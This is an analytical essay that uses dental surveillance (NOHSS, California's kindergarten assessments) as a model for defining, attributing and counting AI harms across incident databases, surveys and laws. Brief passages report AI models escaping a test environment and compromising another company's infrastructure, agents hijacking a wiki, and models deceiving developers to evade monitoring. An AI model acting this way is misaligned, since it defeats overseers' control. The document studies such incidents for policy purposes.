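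Trends can be misleading for the same reason. If a state moved from positive to passive consent and its response rate rose from 50% to 80%, the same 10-point difference would make the improved survey report 3 points more decay, even if children's teeth had not changed. CDC publishes response rates beside the results, which at least lets readers notice when the response rate has changed.

### Rating NOHSS on CDC's nine attributes

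The 2001 CDC guidelines that supply the criteria for choosing a condition to track also list nine attributes for evaluating a surveillance system. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about NOHSS, mainly its children's indicators, and do not come from CDC.

| Attribute | Meaning | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easy the system is to run | A screening takes about a minute, but most states needed help with their surveys | Fair |
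| Flexibility | How easily the system can adapt to new needs | States can record arrested decay separately and keep the old trend, but CSTE took 13 years to revise its first list | Fair |
| Data quality | How complete and valid the data are | ASTDD checks each survey's methods but does not see individual records | Good |
| Acceptability | How willing people and organisations are to take part | 35 states had joined by 2009, with a median response rate of 64% | Fair |
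| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that the system detects | Screeners in Georgia identified over 90% of the children with decay | Good, among children screened |
| Predictive value | The share of recorded cases that are real | Over 90% in Georgia, though it falls as decay becomes rarer | Good |
| Representativeness | How well the data reflect the whole population | States draw probability samples, but many selected children do not take part | Fair |
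| Timeliness | How quickly the system moves from events to usable results | The median survey behind the children's figures in 2009 was about six years old | Poor |
| Stability | Whether the system runs without failure and is available when needed | The federal government closed CDC's dental division in 2025 | Poor |

Most surveillance systems wait for reports, so to be sensitive they must receive them for a large, or at least a known, share of cases. A state that screens 3,000 of its 100,000 third-graders for oral health will find only about 3% of the children with decay, but it can still estimate how common decay is, because it chose the children at random and knows each child's chance of selection. This probability sampling makes a high reporting rate unnecessary and is one of the most valuable parts of the design.

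Predictive value needs more caution, because it depends on how common the condition is. With the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% from the earlier example, and a true prevalence of 20%, screeners would record decay in 22% of children, and 82% of those records would be right. If true prevalence fell to 10%, the calculation would become:

recorded prevalence = 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%

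Only two-thirds of the recorded cases would then be real, and the published figure would have fallen by 39% even though actual decay had halved. False positives make up more of the count as a problem becomes rarer, so a screening that works well for a condition affecting one child in five may be almost useless for one affecting one child in a thousand.

The attributes also conflict. Yearly surveys would improve timeliness, but they would cost more and schools might tire of them. The founders of NOHSS chose affordable surveys over timely ones, but the low rating for stability is harder to defend as a deliberate trade-off.

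### California's kindergarten dental check

Since 2006, California has required every child entering public school to have a dental assessment. This Kindergarten Oral Health Assessment is not part of NOHSS, and it is a useful test of whether a mandate produces better data than a voluntary survey.

*KOHA Data Entry in SCOHR* (Sundararajan and Flores, 2026), a training session for people who handle the data, describes how the information reaches the state. The school sends parents a form, and a dental professional examines the child and completes it. The parent returns the form to the school by May 31 or the end of the school year, whichever comes first. The school compiles its results, and the district combines the results from its schools and enters them into a state reporting system by July 1.

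Information can disappear at each of these steps. Suppose 90% of children had the examination, 90% of their parents returned the form, 90% of schools compiled their forms and 90% of districts reported. Only about 66% of children would appear in the state's data (0.9⁴), even though everyone involved could reasonably think they were doing quite well.

A district could also obey the law without its figures reaching the state. The California Department of Education says districts must report each year to their county education office. State law allowed them to report to either the county or the state system, and in 2025 it only encouraged counties to pass on what they received.

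In San Joaquin County, for example, 11 of 15 school districts submitted data, and 3,832 of 8,422 kindergarteners (46%) had an assessment, according to the Local Oral Health Program's undated leaflet *Kindergarten Oral Health Assessment (KOHA)*. That is well below the median response rate for the voluntary state surveys in 2009, though one county may not be typical of California.

The leaflet also reports untreated decay in one in ten kindergarteners. If that figure describes the children who had an assessment, then about 383 children are known to have had untreated decay. The true share among all 8,422 could range from 5%, if none of the others had it, to 59%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing children.

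The children missing from the data may have worse teeth than those who are assessed. Parents may decline the assessment because they cannot afford it, find a dentist who accepts their insurance, or get time off work, and the same obstacles can leave a child's cavities untreated. The state asks schools to report parents' reasons, which could be good information on access to care if the reports were reliable.

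The oral health system has often not been complete, current or durable. A state legislator requested an audit of California's kindergarten oral health assessment program in April 2025, and the results appeared in November 2026, 20 years after the program's law passed. The California State Auditor's report, *2025-109 Kindergarten Oral Health Assessment*, is subtitled "Insufficient Oversight and Unreliable Data Threaten the Program's Goals". LAist's *California told schools to make sure kids see a dentist* (2026) reports the auditor's finding that many schools do not make sure that young students see a dentist. *Auditor says six California school districts need better data on tooth decay* (Plevin, 2026) reports that all six audited districts had inadequate data.

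Six districts are too few to estimate a statewide rate of compliance, and the auditor did not choose them at random. But the California State Auditor's *Audit Scope and Objectives* called for at least two districts with evidence of high compliance and high screening rates. If the auditor kept to that plan, even districts that looked good in their own reports had inadequate data.

A mandate also does not make examinations comparable. San Joaquin's 3,832 assessments outnumber the children in many states' surveys, but they cover only the families who completed the process, and many different dental professionals carried them out. ASTDD would reject such figures for NOHSS because they do not come from a probability sample. A state can therefore learn more about prevalence by having a few trained screeners examine a few thousand randomly chosen children than from a universal mandate that nobody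 enforces. Laws that require companies to report AI harms could run into the same problem if no one checks whether the reports are complete.

California's programme is meant to find each child who needs a dentist, which a sample survey cannot do because it examines only some children. The programme's failure therefore means losing a way to find these children as well as a source of statistics.

### The closure of CDC's Division of Oral Health

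NOHSS has had better oversight than California's programme, but much of it depended on one federal office. On March 27, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced it would lay off 10,000 full-time employees. Five days later the government eliminated CDC's Division of Oral Health, as ADA News' *CDC's Division of Oral Health eliminated amid federal restructuring* reports. The American Dental Association, the main professional body for US dentists, called for an immediate reversal.

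The division had done much of the work that turned separate state surveys into a national system. According to Malvitz and colleagues, it funded and hosted the website, paid to keep dental questions available on the telephone survey, and checked the quality of the fluoridation data. It also supported the ASTDD epidemiologists who advised the states, and CDC's grants required some states to carry out their surveys.

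It is unclear how much of this work CDC has since restored or moved to other offices. The *Oral Health Data* website was still online in June 2026, so the closure did not erase the published figures. This is only weak evidence that the system still works, because old estimates can stay online without any staff, while new ones require a state to carry out a survey and someone to review and post the results.

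The way NOHSS divides data collection is better evidence of resilience. States run the school screenings, hold the results, and help collect the adult and fluoridation figures. The screening manual is public, so a state can produce a comparable figure without CDC's permission. If CDC stopped publishing altogether, ASTDD or a university could in principle gather the states' results and publish them instead.

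This independence has limits, because federal money also supported ASTDD's technical help and some states' staff. Phipps and colleagues were already warning in 2022 that tight federal and state funding had left surveillance with inadequate and inconsistent staffing. States that relied most on CDC's grants and ASTDD's advice are more likely to stop their surveys than states with strong dental programmes, which will probably continue. Some of the states more likely to stop may also be those where children have the worst access to dentists. If so, losing their data would make the country's oral health look better than it is.

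The system has been useful, but that has not been enough to protect it. State representatives cited its indicators at the 2007 hearing in Congress, and Malvitz and colleagues mention reports, which they call anecdotal, that state figures helped to sustain or expand dental programmes. An agency defending its budget would need stronger evidence that surveillance had changed decisions.

The slow schedule also makes it hard to tell how much damage the closure has done. A state that surveyed its third-graders in 2023–24, as Ohio did, would not be due to repeat the survey until 2028–29. If it then lacked the money or expertise to do so, the first sign would be a missing figure near the end of the decade. A system that published every month would reveal such a failure within weeks.

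## What would count as a case of AI harm?

Tooth decay is unusually easy to define. A trained person can see a cavity and, using ASTDD's threshold of a visible break in the enamel, record it as present or absent. Each cavity is in one child's mouth, so it is clear whose case it is. The screener also doesn't have to find out whether sugar, poor brushing or a lack of fluoride caused it.

Many AI harms lack at least one of these features. Most of the official definitions also count an event only if an AI system helped cause it, so anyone applying them must judge what caused the event, which a school hygienist never has to do.

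### The definitions in use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the broadest official definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, property, communities or the environment. It can also be disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect labour or intellectual property. Health includes psychological harm, property includes financial loss, and use includes deliberate misuse. An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

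The EU AI Act has a narrower term, "serious incident". Article 3 covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

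The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The duty to report serious incidents applies only to some AI systems, so an event can meet the definition without anyone having to report it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The first two require death or bodily injury, either from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people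 or destroys over $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth requires no harm, only that a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

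### Four events under each definition

The following four events are invented. A man dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. A hiring filter rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. A criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to transfer €8,000. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) deletes a company's customer records, which have no backup.

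| Event | OECD incident? | What would be only an OECD hazard | EU serious incident? | California critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot conversations | Yes, if the conversations contributed to the death | The chatbot encourages suicide, but the man ignores it and comes to no harm | Yes, if he would probably have lived without the chatbot's failure | Probably not: one death, and no clear loss of control |
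| Hiring filter | Yes, as a breach of rights | The employer finds the bias before using the filter | Probably, if it affects many applicants | No: no death, injury or loss of property |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Yes, as misuse that causes financial loss | The father recognises the fraud and sends nothing | Probably not: the software worked as designed | No: a person directed the fraud, and the loss was far below $1 billion |
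| Deleted records | Yes, as harm to property | An engineer stops the agent in time | Possibly, depending on the records | No, unless the loss exceeded $1 billion and the agent had evaded control |

An official counting these events would get four under the OECD definition and none under California's. The EU total is uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example much like the hiring filter, a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But it limits the clause on fundamental rights to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", so a filter that turned away six older applicants at a small firm might not qualify.

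The fraud does not fit the draft guidance well. The draft defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but the voice-cloning software did exactly what its user wanted. The draft does cover foreseeable misuse, though, and a lawyer could argue that fraud is a foreseeable misuse of such software. The test for serious damage to property is whether the owner can still use the property as intended, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a broken machine better than an emptied bank account. Whether the deleted records count depends largely on whose they were. The European Commission lists the permanent loss of patient data, civil registries or financial transactions as a sign that a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, so a hospital's records would qualify more easily than a shop's.

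Events like the last two have already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam in which AI played a part and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Wei and Heim also found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" is. Their working definition includes near misses, which the OECD would call hazards.

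The California law counts a model deceiving its developer as an incident even if nobody is hurt, while the OECD and EU definitions do not. Similar events have tested the EU rules. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report of that breach but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI also filed an EU report after AI agents hijacked a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from that event and that the obligation the report was meant to meet is unclear.

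There is a good argument for counting precursors to harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical sectors treat them as incidents. But they should be counted separately from harms. Dentists care about weakened enamel too, but if a state started including white spots in its count of cavities, reported decay would jump even if nobody's teeth had changed.

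A public catalogue can also go wrong by making publicity part of its definition of an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIAAIC Repository, which collects AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident partly as an event that "becomes public". Under that definition, a harm that nobody reports is not an incident, so it is impossible to ask what share of incidents the catalogue has missed.

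### Attributing the harm to AI

Sometimes the cause is clear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Without the false alarm, the police would have had no reason to come.

The same collection of 1,331 incidents involving children includes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. It is much harder to know what would have happened to him without the chatbot. Jiao and colleagues code the case as loss of life and record the main failure as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They state that their codes show an association between a failure and a harm, not that one caused the other.

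The European Commission's draft uses a stricter test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes qualify, for example when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. The rule is sensible for an investigator with access to the scan, the software and the doctor, but someone who sorts press reports usually has access to none of these.

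Some databases therefore record how sure their coders are. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites work that attaches confidence labels to causal claims, and Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy in which coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead rates the severity of each harm as direct, indirect or inferred, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). These categories mix two questions, because "indirect" describes the route from the AI system to the harm and "inferred" describes the evidence. The misread scan, for example, is an indirect cause, but the hospital may have excellent evidence for it.

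### Harms that also occur without AI

People died by suicide, lost money to impostors and faced age discrimination long before AI, so it is difficult to count the cases due to AI even with good records.

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot, that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it, and that using it raises this risk by 5%:

deaths without the chatbot = 10,000,000 × 10/100,000 = 1,000

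deaths with the chatbot = 1,000 × 1.05 = 1,050

The chatbot has caused 50 of the 1,050 deaths among its users. If nothing in the records distinguishes these 50 from the rest, the chance that it caused any particular death is 50/1,050, or about 5%. An official who counts only deaths that the chatbot probably caused will therefore count none, while counting every user who died will give 1,050.

An epidemiologist could estimate the 50 without classifying individual deaths, by comparing death rates among similar people who do and don't use the chatbot. Researchers estimate deaths from smoking in a similar way. But the estimate is reliable only if the two groups are well matched, and people who confide in a chatbot at night may already be lonelier or more distressed than those who don't.

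For fraud, it may be impossible to get evidence that AI was used. The father in the example can't tell whether software or a talented mimic produced his daughter's voice. The closest equivalent to the dental approach would be to count all fraud by impersonation, whatever the technology, just as screeners count cavities whatever their cause. Police could apply that definition consistently. A large effect of AI on fraud would show up in the counts, but a small one could be lost in the normal variation in crime.

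### Products that change under the same name

A cavity is the same thing in 2026 as it was in 2001, but ChatGPT became a different product between January and December 2025 while keeping its name.

Mengesha and colleagues used figures that OpenAI had published to estimate how ChatGPT's default model responded in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By their estimate, about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. If users had raised the subject equally often every month, the average for 2025 would be:

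(7 × 60% + 2 × 20% + 3 × 8%)/12 ≈ 40%

The chatbot did not behave like that in any of the three periods. OpenAI also decides which responses are desirable, so a change in its standard could look like a change in its product.

A case record should contain the model version and the date of use as well as the product's name. The categories used to classify incidents also need to stay useful as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Coders using that list would have to put most current incidents under "other". Categories based on what happened to the person, such as a death or a financial loss, should stay useful much longer than categories based on the technology.

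### Harms with no individual case

A dental survey adds up children. Some AI harms are real in total but have no identifiable cases to add.

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants, all equally qualified, go through the hiring filter, which accepts 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older. At the younger group's rate, another 100 older applicants would have passed. Those 100 people lost a fair chance at a job, but no one can identify them among the 800 older applicants who were rejected. It therefore makes sense to count the filter as one case, a biased system that harmed an estimated 100 people.

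Lost skills are even harder to count as cases, because no single event marks the loss. A doctor who relies on AI to read scans may slowly become worse at reading them unaided, yet never make an error that a patient notices. The OECD definition could include this, since it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, but no one would know when to file a report. The dental design suits this harm better than incident reporting does, because a survey could test a sample of doctors without the software every few years.

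Coders already run into this problem. Jiao and colleagues coded each of 1,331 incidents for one harm to an individual and one to a wider population. For 112 incidents (8.4%), the reports did not support any category of individual harm.

Even when a harm has individual victims, the number of entries in a database can be very different from the number of people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these harms came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A second catalogue, the OECD's incident monitor, produced 77 matches for the same year. Three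 individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) offers a workable rule for grouping reports. A harmful event or continuous episode counts as one incident, which includes any later lawsuit, fine or recall. A language model groups the reports and is instructed to keep them separate when a match is uncertain, because a wrong merge erases an incident, whereas a missed one leaves a duplicate. This is reasonable for a catalogue that people search, but it inflates the total, especially for events with heavy press coverage.

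### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

An epidemiologist could fairly object that health departments routinely deal with uncertain cases. For many diseases, they classify cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. With measles, a fever and a rash may be enough to suspect a case, and a laboratory test can confirm it.

Health agencies also revise their definitions while keeping their figures comparable over time. When ASTDD gave arrested decay its own category, it still included it in the old count. A register of AI harms could likewise add a new category and keep publishing the total under the old rules for some years.

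This answers much of the objection that AI harms are too vague to count, but it helps less with establishing cause. No test shows that a chatbot caused a suicide in the way that a lab test shows a patient has measles, so "confirmed" would have to mean something weaker for AI harms.

As an unofficial example, a case of chatbot-related self-harm could be defined as one person who deliberately injures themselves, or dies by suicide, within 30 days of using a chatbot. Repeated injuries within the same 30 days would count as one case. The record would include the product and, where known, the model version.

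| Level | Evidence of self-harm | Evidence about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A report from the person, a relative, a clinician or the press | The person used a chatbot, and whoever made the report believes it contributed |
| Probable | A medical or death record | Messages or a witness show that the person discussed self-harm with the chatbot |
| Confirmed | A medical or death record | Complete logs show that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, gave practical help with it or failed to discourage it, and two reviewers independently agree |

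A confirmed case shows that the chatbot responded badly and that self-harm followed, but not whether a better response would have prevented the self-harm. If a man had already made a firm plan to kill himself and the chatbot gave him one careless answer the night before he died, his would be a confirmed case even if the answer had made no difference.

This definition would miss other people. Someone might withdraw from friends over eight months of conversations with a companion chatbot and never mention self-harm to it. At most, this would be a suspected case. Jiao and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which no single message crosses a safety threshold but the conversations together end in harm. The 30-day limit would also exclude a person who stopped using the chatbot six weeks earlier. A longer limit would include that person, but also many others whose self-harm was unrelated to the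 chatbot.

The definition also depends heavily on who keeps records. Return to the 1,050 deaths, and suppose that the chatbot responded badly to 40 of the 50 people whose deaths it caused and to 60 of the other 1,000. If complete logs exist for half of each group, reviewers will confirm:

20 + 30 = 50 cases

This count happens to equal the true number of deaths due to the chatbot, but the chatbot did not cause 30 of the 50 confirmed deaths. If the company started keeping every log, the confirmed count would double to 100 without any change in the harm. A company that deleted its logs after a week would have almost no confirmed cases and might look safer than its competitors.

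The suspected level needs no logs, so it would catch people whom the stricter levels miss, but its count could jump if a widely reported lawsuit prompted hundreds of families to come forward about earlier deaths. A register should therefore publish the three levels separately, along with the share of cases for which it obtained complete logs. The confirmed count would then be a useful record of serious chatbot failures, though not an estimate of deaths caused by chatbots.

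### How well do people and models agree?

A definition is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Several studies have measured this agreement for AI incidents, but they used different measures and tasks, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What coders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm to children; type of failure | Krippendorff's alpha 0.73; 0.67 | Not measured |
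| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars; about chatbots and self-harm | Kappa 0.56; 0.68 | Kappa 0.69; 0.81 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. By the usual convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. Their two coders disagreed most over categories that overlap, such as improper and malicious use.

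In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. This is weak evidence, because only three people rated the incidents with cars, only four rated the incidents with chatbots, and the model ran once. The model also did clearly worse than people on one part of the task, deciding whether the harmful event had occurred in the incidents with cars (0.51, compared with 0.80 between people).

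Two other studies tested older models. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), coders labelled how organisations had responded to AI harms and who was involved. They agreed on 93% of the responses and 90% of the people or groups, and GPT-4 Turbo matched their labels 87% and 79% of the time. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which compared labels for 16 security incidents, the overlap averaged 0.71 between people and about 0.55 between people and ChatGPT. The coders differed most over harm, partly, according to the study, because two of them had less background in the subject. Current models may well do better on both tasks.

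These figures are not much worse than some from dentistry, where two hygienists with little training in survey methods reached a kappa of 0.6 against a dentist. But the hygienists were being compared with a dentist, while two people who read the same news article are compared only with each other, and they can agree perfectly and both be wrong because the article left something out.

Coders also need a rule for missing information. A dental screener who is unsure records no decay, but AI studies have sometimes done the opposite. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), coders assumed the worst when they could not tell whether harm had occurred. For example, when a report described a chatbot that had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as wrong and the user as significantly harmed. Assuming the worst helps researchers who want to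 know what could go wrong, but it inflates a count of actual harms. It may also be harder to do consistently. When Jiao and colleagues had coders flag plausible worst cases, kappa was only 0.58, the lowest agreement in their study.

Raters can agree much more closely when they have clear rules and good information. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures in the services that run AI models. Two raters tested draft rules on about a fifth of the failures, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then classified all the failures by technical cause, and a second round of labelling on 31 failures gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). Technical causes are probably easier to classify than harms.

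Reviewers of chatbot-related self-harm could train in a similar way, using transcripts chosen by an experienced clinician to include difficult cases. They could probably learn to agree on whether a chatbot had discouraged self-harm, since the transcript records what it said, but training would not enable them to determine the cause of a death from a transcript.

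## Where can data on AI harms come from, and what does each source miss?

A case definition is useful only if there is data to apply it to. NOHSS relies on surveys, direct examinations, administrative records and registries, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Source in oral health | Closest AI counterpart | Who holds the data | Who is missing | What would make companies comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
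| Telephone survey of adults; survey of parents | Surveys of AI users | Pollsters and universities | People who have died; people who don't know that AI affected them | The same questions to a random sample, with the product named |
| School screening | Reviewers reading a random sample of conversations | Developers and deployers | Users of systems that keep no logs | One sampling rule, one written definition and shared training |
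| Medicaid and water records | Company records of complaints and banned accounts; hospital, police and insurance records | Companies, public agencies and insurers | People who never complain or seek help | A field for product and model version; published figures on how hard each company looks |
| Cancer registries and death records | Incident databases; mandatory collision reports | Non-profit groups, the OECD and regulators | People whose harm no journalist covers, or no law requires anyone to report | A duty to report every case that meets one definition |

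The method in the second row is the closest to what dental screeners do in schools, but it is the hardest for an outsider to carry out because the companies hold the conversations. Companies analyse their own logs, as OpenAI did for conversations about suicide, but each applies its own rules. A reader of transcripts also sees less than a dental screener does, because the harm from a conversation usually happens after it ends.

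The numbers in a company's enforcement records rise when it spends more on detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, used several such records, including the number of accounts Anthropic had banned, to build an index of incidents. If one company bans 10,000 accounts for fraud and a rival bans 2,000, the first may have more fraudsters among its users or more staff looking for them. Complaints can also count the same event more than once, since several users can report it.

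### How a news story becomes an incident

Most public counts of AI harm come from the fourth row, particularly from two catalogues of news. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit reports, which human editors then review. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the database, explains that all reports about the same incident share a number. Abraham and colleagues report that the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 13, 2025. Its editors' guide, which Mengesha and colleagues quote, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", so an entry does not mean that anyone has established the facts.

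The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes its use of Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. This finds far more stories than volunteers could, but the results depend on the software. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the monitor used a different method before November 2024, so a change in its figures across that date may come from the change in method.

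Duplicates arise when journalists return to a story. One death can produce three clusters of articles months apart, covering the death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both catalogues with the AIAAIC Repository and first joined records that shared an incident number or an article's address. Two newspapers' reports of one event may share neither, so the study used its language model to match those. For events that appeared only in the OECD monitor, the model first discarded stories without actual harm and stories in which AI played no part, such as those about ordinary malware.

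Some entries don't describe a single event. Mengesha and colleagues found composite stories, articles explaining a general pattern, and accounts of weaknesses that might cause harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes group several incidents under one title. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. That uncertainty is probably greatest for diffuse harms, which is a bigger problem for a register than uncertainty that is the same for every kind of harm.

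Besides acute, dramatic events, news-based databases probably favour incidents that are novel or have a human story, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive or evade their users. Favouring novelty can distort trends, because journalists may cover a type of harm less as it becomes familiar. If a harm doubled from 1,000 cases one year to 2,000 the next while the share that journalists covered fell from 2% to 1%, the database would gain 20 entries in both years. Public attention can also increase the share of cases reported, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suspects that growing underreporting has a much larger effect.

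This makes the published trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and those involving malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. It is more likely that reporters moved on to deepfakes and chatbots than that employers fixed their hiring filters that year. A language model sorted the incidents into these categories, and AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* acknowledges that the model still misclassifies some.

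The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports by theme into 14 groups and finds some rising, some falling and some intermittent. These trends are in each group's share of coverage, which can fall even when its number of reports rises. For example, if privacy stories went from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share would halve.

The most serious gap for comparing companies is that many entries don't name the developer. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Someone scammed by a fake video in a Facebook advertisement knows where the advertisement appeared but not which tool made the video, so the entry names Meta but not the toolmaker. Some developers may therefore have few recorded incidents because their products are hard to trace.

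### What users can report, and what they can't

A survey can reach people journalists would not write about. The largest recent example is a study of people aged 15 to 22 by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup cautions that this could be because lonely people turn to AI, because AI affects their social lives, or because something else explains both.

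*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes a survey of 15,925 people in 16 countries, conducted between May 28 and August 21, 2026. Gallup drew a probability sample and interviewed people face to face in only two of the countries. In the other 14 it used online samples of a kind that ASTDD would not accept from a state. People who join online panels may well use AI more than those who don't, so a gap between two countries could come from how people were recruited. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the companions.

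Differences in wording also make surveys hard to compare. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of internet-using American adults interact socially with AI, but it counts anyone who has used a language model for "social, emotional and personal purposes". A 19-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to word an apology might be counted without having used AI "as a companion" in Gallup's sense. We can't tell from these two figures whether companion use is more common among the young. A comparison would need one shared set of questions, as in the dental telephone survey.

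Even with good questions, surveys are poor at finding rare harms from particular products. If 5% of Gallup's participants used a companion app and 1% of those users had been seriously harmed, the survey would include about 796 users, about 8 of whom had been harmed. With a random sample, the true share of users harmed could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%, which is too wide a range to rank the app against a competitor.

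Experiments can settle some questions about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell in the 14-day group relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also met more people in person. Participants knew which group they were in and had to be willing to stop using AI, so the size of the effect may not hold for all users.

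Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. They missed out on company because they no longer asked a colleague or friend for help. Gallup's question about companions would not identify these people as at risk, and few of them would have blamed their loneliness on a tool for writing emails. Like the parents in Georgia who did not know whether their child had a cavity, they can't report a harm they haven't noticed. The two methods work best together, with an experiment to establish which uses cause harm and then a regular survey to measure how common those uses are.

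### Recording when experts correct AI

When a professional checks an AI's advice, errors can be recorded before they reach anyone else. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes collecting these records in a standard form. Software would reduce each exchange between an expert and an AI to eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, how severe the harm would be if the conclusion were wrong, whether the conclusion follows the applicable policy, whether evidence supports the reasons, whether the expert overrode the conclusion, and the corrected answer.

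In the paper's example, a loan officer asks an AI whether to approve a mortgage. The AI recommends rejection because the applicant has a short employment history. A second model, acting as judge, finds that the recommendation follows the lender's policy but that its reason has little support in research, and flags the answer. The officer overrides the recommendation and adds context, and the AI then recommends conditional approval. No newspaper would report this, and the applicant would probably never know they had nearly been refused.

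Like the dental screening, the idea uses a few fixed categories and a written rule. Tempest-Walters takes another precedent from CDC, which gave over 500 laboratories a common reference method for measuring cholesterol because researchers could not compare populations until the laboratories agreed. The equivalent for AI would be a shared set of exchanges, already scored by experts, that every company's judge would have to score correctly before anyone used its figures. As minimum standards of this sort, the proposal requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.61 between judge and experts, and a judge from a different model family than the model it assesses.

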